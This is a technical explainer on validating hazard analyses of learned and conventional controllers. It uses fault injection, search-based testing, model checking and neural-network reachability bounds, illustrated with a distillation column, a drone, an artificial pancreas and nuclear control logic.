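The frozen sensor causes no harm while the cooling water flows, because the true pressure matches its reading of 1.2 bar. A tester who injected one fault at a time would therefore record this fault as harmless, but a real sensor could stay frozen for months until a cooling failure made it dangerous.

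### A grid of 1,200 runs and what it omits

A single frozen reading is one case among many. To cover more of them, testers vary each property of the fault in steps and run every combination. For the column's pressure sensor, a grid might include:

- five fault types: frozen reading, constant offset, slow drift, random noise and delay;
- six sizes of each fault;
- ten start times, some before the cooling failure and some after it;
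- four plant loads: 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent.

That makes 5 × 6 × 10 × 4 = 1,200 runs. If each run takes a minute to compute, the grid takes 20 hours.

The grid covers only one sensor. Each sensor has 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 possible faults, so testing every pair of faults on the pressure sensor and the flow meter would take 300 × 300 × 4 = 360,000 runs, or 250 days at the same speed. Pairs matter because a network may tolerate one false reading by using the other sensor but fail when both are wrong. Adding a third sensor or a range of feed compositions would make a full grid impractical.

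The 1,200 runs also leave gaps between the points they test. A network that fails only between 85 and 95 percent load would pass all of them. Testers can reasonably interpolate where the response is smooth, but both plants and networks can change abruptly, as Janošovský and colleagues' simulated ammonia reactor did.

The share of runs that end in harm depends on which faults the tester chose to include. If 60 of the 1,200 runs exceed 4.2 bar, 5 percent of the grid has failed, but the tester could raise or lower that share by including more or fewer large faults. The 5 percent is therefore not the chance that the column will fail in service. To estimate that chance, the tester would need to know how often each fault occurs in the real plant.

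### A drone in rising wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published attempt to combine STPA with perturbation tests of a learned controller, though it studies a drone rather than a plant. The drone is a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest, and its controller was trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. The controller's network turns observations directly into actions, so an analyst has no separate steering or avoidance command to examine. *RL-STPA* therefore divides the mission by time into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Each subtask has its own tests, although the network learns the whole mission at once.

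Their method calls for a wide range of perturbations. The sensors may have noise, a delay of up to five frames or up to half their view blocked. The actuators may respond late or inaccurately. The surroundings may include wind, fog and moving obstacles. The published results cover much less, namely wind and the arrangement of trees, and only for obstacle avoidance. In each evaluation, the drone started a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach a target on the other side. They ran 20 attempts per evaluation, and success fell as the wind rose:

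| Wind speed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9.0 m/s | 55% |
| 18.0 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, success was 90 percent.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence for that limit is thin. The 95 percent success rate reflects one failure in only 20 attempts, which leaves the true failure rate very uncertain. They ran no tests between 4.5 and 9.0 m/s, so the results do not show where performance begins to collapse.

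The score also doesn't measure whether the drone stayed within its safety limit. The analysis lists "violates minimum separation from obstacles" as a hazard and sets the minimum at 0.25 m. In still air with one tree, the drone came closer than that, but every attempt counted as a success because it reached the target, so the 100 percent success rate includes runs in which a listed hazard occurred. Scoring the column by product purity alone would similarly count a run as a success even if the pressure had passed its limit.

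Testing one subtask at a time makes the work manageable but may miss failures that arise in the transitions between subtasks. A drone that reaches the trees fast and already off course might do worse than one that starts from a fixed distance. A plant controller faces similar transitions, such as the one from startup to normal operation.

After the tests, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with stronger wind and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results to later work, so it is not known whether the changes helped, and the table above does not apply to the retrained drone. They say that their method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario and that perturbation tests may miss rare cases.

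### Faults in an artificial pancreas

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a much larger campaign on medical devices with conventional controllers. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose, calculates a dose of insulin and delivers it through a pump. Too much insulin makes glucose fall dangerously low, and too little lets it rise. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) used the accident model underlying STPA to identify when each control action would be unsafe, then injected faults to produce hazardous runs.

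They described each context by four quantities: glucose, its rate of change, the insulin still active in the body, and that insulin's rate of change. The controller has four possible actions, which are to decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin dose. This produced twelve rules. One of them, with *G* for glucose, *I* for active insulin and *β* for a threshold, reads:

*G* > target, d*G*/d*t* > 0, d*I*/d*t* < 0 and *I* < *β* ⇒ do not decrease insulin.

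Under this rule, a smaller insulin dose would be unsafe when glucose is high and rising and the remaining insulin is low and falling. The analysts supplied the form of the rule, and an optimiser fitted *β* to simulated data. An equivalent rule for the column would forbid raising steam while pressure is above a threshold and rising.

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's inputs, outputs and internal variables. The faults set these variables to zero, froze them, pushed them to their highest or lowest allowed values, or added and subtracted errors. The team varied each fault's start time and duration and the patient's initial glucose, which gave 882 injections per patient. Each of the two simulators had ten simulated patients, so there were 8,820 runs per simulator. Each run represented about 12 hours without meals or exercise.

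Hazards followed in 33.9 percent of runs on one simulator and 39.3 percent on the other. As with the column's grid, these shares reflect the chosen faults and are not failure rates for real patients. The differences between patients are more informative. On the first simulator, the share ranged from 6.7 percent for one patient to 92.4 percent for another, with the same controller and fault campaign. Similarly, a test on one plant may be weak evidence about another of the same design, or about the same plant once its condenser has fouled.

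In 7.1 percent of the hazardous runs on the first simulator (roughly 210 runs), the hazard began before the fault was injected, so the fault did not cause it. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have attributed these hazards to the fault. Repeating each run without the fault would distinguish them from hazards due to the fault, and would also expose weaknesses in the controller that cause hazards without any fault.

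The study also gives limited evidence about completeness, because its measure of harm did not depend on the twelve rules. Zhou and colleagues applied an established risk index to the patient's glucose to identify hazardous runs, then checked whether a monitor applying the rules had raised an alarm beforehand. If the analysis had missed an important context, some hazards should have occurred without an alarm. With fitted thresholds, the monitor missed less than 1 percent of hazardous samples on one simulator and 2 percent on the other.

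With unfitted thresholds, the same rules missed 21 percent on the first simulator, so a list can name the right contexts and still fail in use because its thresholds are wrong. The good result is also narrow in scope, because the optimiser fitted the thresholds to runs with the same kinds of faults as the test runs. The runs also included no exercise, so they could not have revealed a gap in the list for dangerous actions during exercise.

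In a further test, the monitor replaced each command it judged unsafe with a correction. This prevented 54 percent of the hazards but created eight new ones. Preventing a hazard by changing the action is stronger evidence that the action mattered than observing that the action and the hazard occurred together. The remaining hazards do not show that the rules are wrong, because a pump that stops delivering insulin cannot remove what is already in the body.

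### Whether the fault took effect

A run may end without harm because the controller handled the fault, or because the fault never put it in danger. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, separate these cases more carefully than most studies. They tested two types of learned policy on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as placing a container on a plate. They call the simulator a digital twin, although the tests involved no live link to a real robot.

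Their eight kinds of fault include hiding a target from the camera, swapping objects in the instruction, changing an object's friction, overriding a gripper command and delaying an arm. They injected 1,600 faults and confirmed from the simulator's records that all had taken effect. Only 1,230 runs then reached the dangerous situation the fault was meant to create. In 699 of those runs, the robot broke a safety rule, and in the other 531 it coped. The remaining 370 runs failed at the task without reaching the danger.

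A tester who counted every run without a violation as a pass would report 901 passes, but only 531 of them are evidence that the robot can handle the danger. Freezing the column's pressure sensor without stopping the cooling water would likewise produce a pass that is not evidence that the controller can handle the danger.

For each injected fault, Tian and colleagues also ran a control in which the intervention changed nothing, and a repeat with the same settings. None of the 1,600 controls produced a false report of a safety violation, and all 1,600 repeats matched. The controls guard against the confusion that arose in the pancreas runs, where some hazards came before the fault.

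One fault changes when an arm releases an object during a handover, and all 200 runs with this fault broke a safety rule. The fault interferes with the command itself, so it largely tests whether releasing too early is dangerous. Like forcing the steam valve open, it provides little evidence about whether the policy would release the object too early without the fault.

The robots could also complete a task after doing something unsafe. In a separate comparison, Tian and colleagues counted 82 such runs among 515 valid tests. In one example, the instruction "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". The robot broke a safety rule by releasing an object in the wrong place, and later completed the original task. A check of the final state alone would have recorded a success. Testers of a plant controller should likewise check the pressure throughout the run.

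The same comparison gave each method an equal budget of 600 tests. Tian and colleagues designed their method to cover the possible combinations of task, policy and fault evenly, and compared it with random selection from the permitted faults:

| | Systematic selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried, out of 74 | 74 in every repetition | 59 to 63 |
| Valid tests that broke a safety rule | 35.3% | 36.1% |
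| Distinct patterns of failure found | 27 | 39 |

Systematic selection reached more combinations but found fewer distinct patterns of failure. Coverage measures only how much of a chosen set the tests reached, so tests that cover every entry on a hazard list may still miss dangers.

### Searching for failures

A grid spends most of its runs in places where nothing goes wrong. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. The tester first defines a margin, which for the column could be

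*m* = the smallest value of 4.2 − *P*(*t*) during the run,

where *P*(*t*) is the pressure in bar at time *t*. A negative *m* means that the vessel has exceeded its limit. Suppose a pressure sensor that reads 0.5 bar too low leads to a peak of 3.4 bar, so *m* is 0.8. With an error of 0.7 bar, the peak is 3.9 and *m* is 0.3. The search continues in that direction, because the margin is shrinking, and may find a violation within a few more runs.

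A local search can also get stuck at a point where every small change enlarges the margin, although a failure lies elsewhere. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) reports this for a system unusually similar to the column, a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. When the testers varied the steam flow using local search alone, they reduced the margin considerably but found no violation. They found violations when they combined local search with random sampling or with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse point so that the search doesn't stay stuck. If they had stopped after the local search, they might have concluded that the controller was sound.

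*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still uses the steam condenser as a benchmark, along with four other systems from a 2025 competition for tools that search for violations. The competition records how many of ten searches succeed and how many simulations they need, so its results measure the tools more than the safety of the condenser. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used to compare control and fault-detection methods, would be a more natural setting for a process engineer. Published fault-injection tests of learned controllers on it seem to be scarce, so the evidence for whole process plants remains indirect.

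The choice of margin matters for well-trained controllers. Many search methods look for low reward. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that a good controller earns high reward almost everywhere, so reward gives the search little guidance. The paper's method targets likely failures while keeping the tests varied, and it cut testing effort by more than half compared with random tests on four benchmarks. In the column, reward for purity and low steam use might stay high while pressure climbed, so the margin should be based on the hazard.

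Search is useful for checking a hazard list mainly because it needs only a limit, such as 4.2 bar, and an analyst does not have to name the unsafe action or its context. If a search finds that the network overpressures the column after an unlisted combination of cold feed and a slow flow meter, the list is missing an entry. Search will not find a hazard for which nobody set a limit, or a cause outside the inputs it may change. A search that finds nothing may also have stopped too soon.

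### When the faults come from the list

Many testers take their faults from the hazard analysis. This is a sensible way to check individual entries, but using the test as evidence that the analysis is complete is circular. If the analysts did not think of a sensor fault, the tester never injects it, and the campaign can cover 100 percent of the listed scenarios without revealing the omission.

The same problem can enter through the simulated plant. *STPA-RL* (2024), which is unrelated to the drone study despite its similar name, uses a learning agent as a tool for the analyst. Its example is the doors between a railway platform and the track. Analysts carried out the first three steps of STPA by hand and used the results to build a small simulation with four door positions, three train states and an obstacle that is present or absent. An agent then learned to open and close the doors.

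The agent was rewarded for safe actions rather than for finding hazards, but its policy remained partly random, so it sometimes chose an unsafe action. The researchers recorded the steps leading to each unsafe action and sorted them into 38 loss scenarios. In one, a door finishes opening just as the train becomes ready to depart, and the agent commands the door to open instead of close.

These sequences can help an analyst see how an unsafe action comes about, but they cannot show that the list is complete. The simulation has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states and two actions, which give 48 combinations, and the analysts' own rules classify half of them as hazardous. An engineer could list them all without training anything. The model does not include a passenger trapped in the gap between the closed platform door and the train, out of the obstacle sensor's view, so exploration could not produce that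 accident. *STPA-RL* acknowledges that the accuracy of its environment depends on the information from STPA.

The hazard frequencies in the simulation depend on how the agent learned and how often the program produced obstacles. Failing to close the door before departure was the most common hazard, at 38 percent of the total, but that figure would be a poor basis for deciding which hazard matters most on a real platform.

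A tester can reduce the circularity by taking faults from a source that the analysts did not write. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the artificial pancreas, matched each type of injected fault to recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration and to reported security weaknesses. Stopped insulin delivery, for example, corresponds to two recalls. Tian and colleagues drew their faults from 107 reports of hazards and failures in 15 research papers. Both sources are independent of any one device's hazard list, though they contain only problems that have already been reported. For the column, maintenance records of sensor and valve failures would serve the same purpose.

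Search methods can also become circular, because some start from failures recorded during training and may do little more than find them again. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies this problem in existing evaluations, along with records of failures that the final controller no longer has. It reruns every case with the final controller and counts only new failures.

After the runs, someone must compare each harmful one with the hazard list. Suppose an independent set of faults drives the column over its limit in 90 runs, and 84 of them match an existing entry. The other six show a gap in the list, even if they all have one cause. If all 90 had matched, the list would have passed a fair test, but only for the faults in that set.

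In this comparison, vaguely worded entries can hide gaps in the list. An entry such as "the controller fails to keep the column safe" would match every accident and make any list look complete. In the drone study, one listed unsafe action was failing to steer away from an obstacle with "sufficient magnitude", which means steering too weakly. In the medium-wind runs, the drone sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too strongly, and Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed both to that entry. Steering too strongly beside a tree is a different action and needs a different constraint, so the tests had arguably found a hazard missing from the list.

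## Model checking and neural-network verification

Fault injection and search-based testing try only a small share of the possible runs, so they can miss failures. A program called a model checker instead examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. Engineers have used model checking mostly on written control logic, and neural networks need related but different tools.

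### How a model checker finds a violation

Suppose an engineer writes this rule for the column: raise steam if purity is low and the cooling water is flowing. The controller reads the cooling-water flow once a minute but acts on the reading it stored a minute earlier. Checking the rule takes four steps:

1. Build a finite model. Each state records the cooling (working or lost), the stored reading (working or lost) and the purity (good or low), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Every minute, cooling and purity may change freely, and the present cooling condition becomes the next stored reading.
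2. Write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and F means "now or at some later step". The entry "raises steam while condenser cooling is lost" becomes G(cooling lost → ¬raise steam), or "at every step, if cooling is lost, the controller does not raise steam".
3. Search all reachable states. The search starts with cooling working, the stored reading at "working" and purity good. One step later the model can be in any of four states, because cooling and purity can each go either way.
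4. Report a counterexample. In one of those four states, cooling has just failed, purity is low and the stored reading is still "working", so the controller raises steam. The model checker prints the sequence that led there.

The engineer then has to decide whether the design or the property is wrong. If a delay of one minute is acceptable, the property can be relaxed to G((cooling lost ∧ X cooling lost) → X ¬raise steam), which forbids raising steam only when cooling is lost and was already lost a minute earlier. No sequence in the model violates this version. No number of test runs could prove this, but the proof covers only what is in the model, which does not include a stored reading that freezes at "working".

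### Listing every context

A model checker needs each entry in the hazard analysis in an exact form. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, supplied one for STPA. Thomas reduces the ways an action can be unsafe to two, provided or not provided, and defines the context as one value for each variable that the stated hazards refer to. A program can then generate every combination, and the team considers timing afterwards.

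Suppose the column's analysts name two hazards, overpressure and a liquid level so low that it uncovers the heating tubes. They choose three variables: pressure (normal, high or above the trip setting), cooling (working or lost) and liquid level at the bottom (low, normal or high). This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 contexts for each control action. For "raise steam", the team might judge them as follows:

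| Cooling | Liquid level | Pressure | Number of contexts | Is raising steam hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Any | Any | 9 | Yes, overpressure |
| Working | Low | Any | 3 | Yes, uncovered tubes |
| Working | Normal or high | High or above trip | 4 | Yes, overpressure |
| Working | Normal or high | Normal | 2 | No |

With two control actions, "raise steam" and "cut steam", each either provided or not provided, the program would produce 2 × 2 × 18 = 72 candidates. According to Thomas, the generated list contains all the hazardous control actions, so engineers only have to delete the harmless ones.

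This does make one part of the analysis complete. A program will include the case where cooling works, the level is low and the pressure is high, which people working from memory could easily skip. In a dissertation with the same title, Thomas (2013) applied the method to a nuclear plant with conventional digital control, analyzing the closing of the valve that isolates a steam generator from the turbine. Four yes-or-no variables described whether a steam-generator tube had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether other systems could supply enough cooling. In seven of the 16 resulting contexts, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. Nuclear engineers and regulators whom Thomas consulted indicated that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven contexts for this valve. Existing controllers did not take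 the other cooling systems into account and might close the valve after any rupture.

The same case shows that a complete table can still omit an important variable, because the program combines only the variables chosen for it. After a tube rupture, closing the valve too early is hazardous because the pressure in the steam generator should come down first. Thomas records this in a column on timing, but steam-generator pressure is not one of the four variables. Adding it with two values would give 32 contexts.

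On the column, deposits might block the thin pipe that connects the pressure gauge to the vessel and freeze the reading, as in the earlier fault-injection example. None of the 18 contexts contains a blocked sensor line, because neither hazard's definition includes one. An analyst could add the variable and get 36 contexts, but would have to think of it first. Such causes belong in the loss scenarios, which Thomas acknowledges still require human input.

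For a learned controller, variables taken from the hazards also leave out conditions that matter only to the network, such as the unfamiliar feed composition mentioned earlier. But engineers can at least use the table to check for missing inputs before training starts. Thomas points out that a controller cannot be designed to act safely if it lacks the values related to the hazards. The column's network described at the outset had no reading of cooling-water flow, and comparing its inputs with the table's three variables would have revealed the omission.

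### From contexts to formulas

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, automatically convert table entries into temporal logic to prevent mistranslations and omissions. They split STPA's four categories into six types. In the formulas below, C is the context, A is the control action, and R is the "release" operator. A R C means that C must hold at least until the controller sends A.

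| How the action is unsafe | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(C → ¬A) | Never send A while C holds |
| Not provided | G((¬C ∧ X C) → X((A R C) ∧ F A)) | Send A at least once before C ends |
| Too early | G((¬C ∧ X C) → ¬A) | Do not send A in the step just before C begins |
| Too late | G(¬C → X(C → A)) | Send A in the first step of C |
| Applied too long | G((C ∧ A) → X(¬C → ¬A)) | Stop sending A when C ends |
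| Stopped too soon | G((C ∧ A) → X(¬A → ¬C)) | Once A has begun, continue until C ends |

Extra clauses, omitted here, cover the case where the context already holds when the system starts. Several formulas correct earlier ones by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, whose rule for "too late" rejected some controllers that had acted on time.

The choice of formula can decide whether a dangerous controller passes verification. For the column's entry "does not cut steam when condenser cooling is lost", suppose that cooling fails for 40 minutes. With steam unchanged and the trip switched off, the vessel reaches its limit after 30 minutes. A controller that cut steam after 35 minutes would satisfy the "not provided" formula because it sent the command before cooling returned. The "too late" formula would reject this controller, but it would also reject one with a harmless delay of one minute. The real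 requirement is a deadline stricter than the first formula and looser than the second. Engineers can write one by chaining X operators or by using a logic with clocks, but they need a plant model or a heat balance to set the number of minutes.

### Proofs that hold for any controller

A property may pass model checking because the controller is safe, or because no controller could violate the property as written. Two published attempts to verify STPA results contain formulas that no controller could violate.

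Kwon and Kwon (2023), in *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking*, modelled two conventional systems, an interlock that cuts high-voltage power when someone opens a door and a car's automatic brake hold. They compared two widely used model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL. By their count, they could write three of the interlock's four safety constraints in NuSMV and all four in UPPAAL, which has clocks. Of the brake hold's 16 constraints, they could write 12 in NuSMV and 13 in UPPAAL. They used counterexamples to correct the models, and every final result they report is "true".

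Some of these results are weak evidence. One interlock constraint concerns a controller that waits too long to turn off the power. The printed formula forbids a state in which the door is open and a clock reads both less than 3 and more than 5. No clock can do that, so the formula would be true even of a controller that never turned off the power. The brake's timing constraint contains the same contradiction, and the results table lists no result for it. Another interlock formula, as printed for NuSMV, reverses its requirement and requires a power-on command whenever the door is open. This is probably a misprint, since the UPPAAL version is correct. If Kwon and Kwon did run it as printed, the result was probably "true" because the door never opens in the model.

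In a bachelor's thesis at Kiel University, *Safety Analysis of the Steam Boiler in SCCharts*, Hamann (2024) studied a larger system that is closer to a process plant. The steam boiler is a standard academic exercise with four pumps, a drain valve, sensors for water level and steam output, and a written control program with five operating modes. Hamann's STPA produced more than 130 unsafe control actions. The software for context tables builds them by brute force and could not display one with more than 16 variables. Sixteen variables with only two values each give 65,536 rows. The boiler's main controller, where a full list of contexts was most needed, exceeded this limit, so the software could not display its table.

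Hamann also listed limescale on the water-level sensor as a possible cause of false readings, but in the loss scenarios, which were written by hand, rather than among the contexts. The analysis therefore found the boiler's equivalent of the column's blocked sensor line through an engineer's knowledge of boilers.

The verification covered much less than the analysis. The full boiler model did not compile, because some signals depended on themselves within a single time step. Hamann verified only the drain valve, the simplest component, which satisfied all three formulas it was checked against. None of the formulas includes the water level, on which most of the valve's unsafe control actions depend. One formula is meant to ensure that the valve reports an error if a command arrives outside the initialisation mode. It begins with F ("at some step") instead of G ("at every step"), so the condition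 "if the mode is not initialisation, then ..." has to be true only once. A run that starts in initialisation satisfies this immediately, whatever the valve does later.

Two checks that take little effort would catch most such errors. The engineer can use the model checker to search for a run that reaches the context, for example one in which the door opens or the cooling fails. The engineer can also put a deliberate fault into the controller and confirm that the property then fails. The learned turbine governor's safety gates would have failed the second check, because no movement of its valve could violate them.

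### Design errors in Finnish nuclear control logic

The strongest practical record comes from VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, which has used model checking on conventional control logic for Finnish nuclear projects since 2008. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) covers more than ten years of this work. VTT had found 57 design errors, 21 of which (37 percent) could have caused a safety system to act when it was not needed. Such errors are hard to find by testing because testers more readily think of cases in which a system should act.

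Pakonen's web page *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, updated in May 2026, describes 22 real errors, at least one of them from a railway. In one example, operators may disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time for maintenance, and the logic enforces this by counting the active switches. If an operator turns the second switch on in the same instant as the first goes off, and then does the same with the third, the logic never registers more than one active switch, and all three subsystems end up disconnected. In another, an operator who acknowledges an alarm before its cause arises prevents the alarm from ever sounding.

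The logic with the three switches had only 49 blocks but 9.9 × 10¹⁴ reachable states. A program that examined a million states a second would need about 31 years to visit them all. NuSMV instead uses logical formulas to represent large sets of states at once. According to *Practical applications of model checking*, a 2017 account of VTT's projects, the errors found often involve scenarios that people would struggle to foresee, such as the exact timing of events.

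These results show that exhaustive search finds real errors in logic designed by professional engineers. They can't show how many errors remained, because the search covers every state but checks only the properties that someone wrote. Pakonen and colleagues note that requirement documents typically omit self-evident rules, such as a ban on contradictory commands, so analysts have to add these themselves. In one of Pakonen's examples, the logic for closing a device could switch its command on and off repeatedly if an operator held the button too long. The analyst wrote a property against this only after a related fault in a separate research study suggested it. The same pattern occurred in several functions of the system.

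VTT also leaves the plant out of its models, so the logic's inputs can change in any way, including ways that are physically very unlikely, such as a measurement falling sharply within one processing cycle. This produces some far-fetched counterexamples, but a property that passes will hold however the plant behaves, and an error like the column's unlimited condenser cannot affect the result. Pakonen and colleagues explain that an accurate plant model is hard to build and may accidentally exclude behaviour that matters for safety. Without a plant model, the checker can establish only which commands the logic sends. A simulator or a heat balance is needed to determine whether those commands would overpressure a vessel.

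### Bounding what a neural network can do

The model checker NuSMV works on true-or-false values and whole numbers, whereas a neural network computes with decimal numbers from continuous readings. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit can therefore be off or on, so 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verification tools avoid listing them all by calculating bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs.

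A network with a single unit is enough to show the idea. Let *P* be the column's pressure in bar and *u* the steam command, from −1 (fully cut) to 0 (unchanged):

*u* = −2 × max(0, *P* − 1.2), but never below −1.

Verification proves that the network commands −1, cutting steam completely, at every pressure from 1.7 to 4.2 bar, including pressures between the points of a test grid. The proof needs no plant model, but it assumes that the network receives the true pressure.

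To find out whether the vessel stays within its limit, the analyst has to close the loop. Reachability analysis starts from a range of possible states and calculates bounds on where the plant and controller together could be after each step. Suppose that after cooling is lost the pressure changes by 0.1 + 0.15*u* bar a minute. With steam unchanged, it then rises at the 0.1 bar a minute used in the earlier simulator runs. If it starts somewhere between 1.2 and 1.3 bar, the command lies between −0.2 and 0, and the change lies between 0.07 and 0.1 bar. Adding the lowest change to the lowest pressure and the highest to the highest gives 1.27 to 1.40 bar after one minute. Repeating the calculation gives:

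| Minutes after cooling is lost | Pressures the model can really reach (bar) | Calculated bounds (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 to 1.30 | 1.20 to 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.30 to 1.37 | 1.27 to 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.48 to 1.49 | 1.30 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.52 to 1.53 | 1.06 to 2.12 |
| 19 | 1.53 | 0.61 to 3.02 |

The bounds always contain the model's true pressures, so if they had stayed below the 4.2 bar trip setting for the whole period, the analyst would have proved the model safe from every starting pressure in the range. Here the upper bound passes the trip setting after 19 minutes, although the modelled pressure never exceeds 1.54 bar. The method treats pressure and steam as independent, so it allows for high pressure with no cut in steam, a combination this network never produces. After about eight minutes, the upper bound rises by 0.1 bar a minute, as it would if the network did nothing. Unlike a counterexample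 from a model checker, a bound that crosses the limit does not show that the model is unsafe.

A better method tracks how the command depends on the pressure. Substituting the formula for *u* gives a next pressure of *P* + 0.1 − 0.3(*P* − 1.2) when *P* is between 1.2 and 1.7 bar, which reproduces the middle column of the table exactly. For larger networks, analysts can bound the true response with straight lines above and below it, or divide the starting range into smaller pieces and bound each separately.

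Three things limit this method. Every unit that may be off or on within the range either loosens the bounds or requires another split. The bounds also loosen over time. In the example, the calculated range widens by 30 percent in each of the first two minutes, while the real one narrows by 30 percent. For a process plant, the most severe limit is usually the number of variables. A column with 40 trays, each described by an amount of liquid and its composition, has 80 variables, and dividing each into ten pieces would give 10⁸⁰ cases. An analyst would have to reduce the column to a few variables and show that the reduced model keeps the mechanism behind the hazard. If the reduced model had the unlimited condenser, the bounds would stay at normal pressure and the "proof" would succeed for any network.

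Some researchers therefore verify the network separately from the plant. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) does this for an artificial pancreas in which a neural network predicts blood glucose and a separate algorithm uses the prediction to set the insulin dose. The paper uses formal verification to check the network against properties based on human metabolism, for example that insulin lowers glucose, that a meal raises it, and that glucose cannot change faster than established physiological limits. Because these properties do not come from a list of unsafe control actions, they can expose a fault that the hazard analysis missed. For the column, an engineer could similarly require that a higher pressure reading never leads to a command for more steam when all other readings are unchanged.

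Bagheri and colleagues argue that the dosing algorithm can be assessed on its own if the predictions are accurate, an assumption that still has to be checked. Their study does not cover the network's safe integration into the device, including checks while it runs. They knew of only one earlier attempt to verify a machine-learning component in an artificial pancreas, whose network has few inputs compared with one controlling a refinery column. Published reachability proofs for a learned controller on a full process plant are even harder to find.

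## Hazard analyses compared with each other and with real accidents

Engineers can check a hazard analysis by seeing whether it listed what later went wrong in the working plant. They can also have another team analyze the same plant, with the same method or a different one, and see what the first team left out. All the published evidence below comes from plants with conventional control.

### Three measures of what an analysis finds

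Many comparisons of methods describe how each one works. VTT did this in a 2014 review of fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider, one component at a time, how it could fail and what would follow. Such a review can't show how much each method misses, because that requires checking the method's findings against a reference and counting what is missing. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas used three references: a second team working independently with the same method, the findings of other methods, and accidents that had happened.

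Suppose a HAZOP team lists 20 hazards for the column, all of them real. The three measures might come out as follows:

| Measure | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between analysts | A second HAZOP team lists 20 real hazards, 12 of them the same | 12 of 28 different hazards, or 43% |
| Coverage against another method | An STPA of the column lists 25 hazards, 15 of them also in the HAZOP | 15 of 25, or 60% |
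| Coverage against accidents | Accidents on similar columns had 10 contributing factors, 5 of them in the HAZOP | 5 of 10, or 50% |

Poor agreement between two analyses shows that at least one list is incomplete. The two HAZOP teams found 28 different hazards between them, so neither list can be more than 71 percent complete (20 of 28). Good agreement is weaker evidence of completeness, because two teams of process engineers could produce identical lists that both omit a slightly unusual feed that the network handles badly. Analysts can also use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both teams missed, but this requires further statistical assumptions.

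Suokas applied the three measures to HAZOP and to work safety analysis, a method for examining the tasks that workers carry out. He compared the results at the level of hazards, deviations and the factors that determine them, since two teams may agree that a vessel could burst but disagree about why. He also judged the practical importance of each disagreement by the number of remedies that followed from the analysis, the number of accidents and the days of work lost. Both methods produced much useful information but left obvious gaps in the accident contributors they identified. Suokas traced many of the omissions to the methods' search procedures, which in practice work more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm, so the result depends on what the team members happen to think of.

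Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, reached a similar view after surveying ten offshore operating companies. They say that HAZOP covers possible deviations very thoroughly, but that identifying all the resulting hazards depends critically on the skill of the team's leader and members. HAZOP gives a team several chances to find the same scenario, because a closed valve may come up under "no flow" in one pipe and "high pressure" in the next. Rushton and colleagues point out that this repetition can make meetings tedious and discourage people from suggesting causes.

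### Sixty-nine incidents and four methods

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used a larger set of real events, with 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents collected from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank called FACTS. They used the descriptions as evidence of what had contributed to each event, then judged which of these contributors each of four methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, in which analysts consider what happens if an operator omits a step or does it wrongly; and the management oversight and risk tree, a standard chart of possible failings in equipment, supervision and management.

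| Where the contributor lay | Share judged identifiable |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment and process | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All contributors | 55% |

The shares combine the results of all four methods, so they can't be used to rank HAZOP against the others. They do suggest that a conventional analysis is likely to miss many of the factors behind later incidents, especially those that don't involve hardware.

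Suokas and Pyy found that the hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. Such misdiagnosis resembles the column network's mistake over lost cooling. In the Finnish incidents a person would have made the misdiagnosis, and a network may go wrong for different reasons. Still, if analysts struggle to foresee how a trained operator might misjudge the state of a plant, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a network whose rule they cannot interpret.

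The 55 percent is the study's judgement about hypothetical analyses, and the true share could well be lower. Someone who already knows that a blocked pipe caused an explosion may easily believe that a HAZOP team would have asked about blocked pipes, but a real team would have had to pick out that pipe among hundreds, perhaps after days of meetings.

### Why accident records can mislead in both directions

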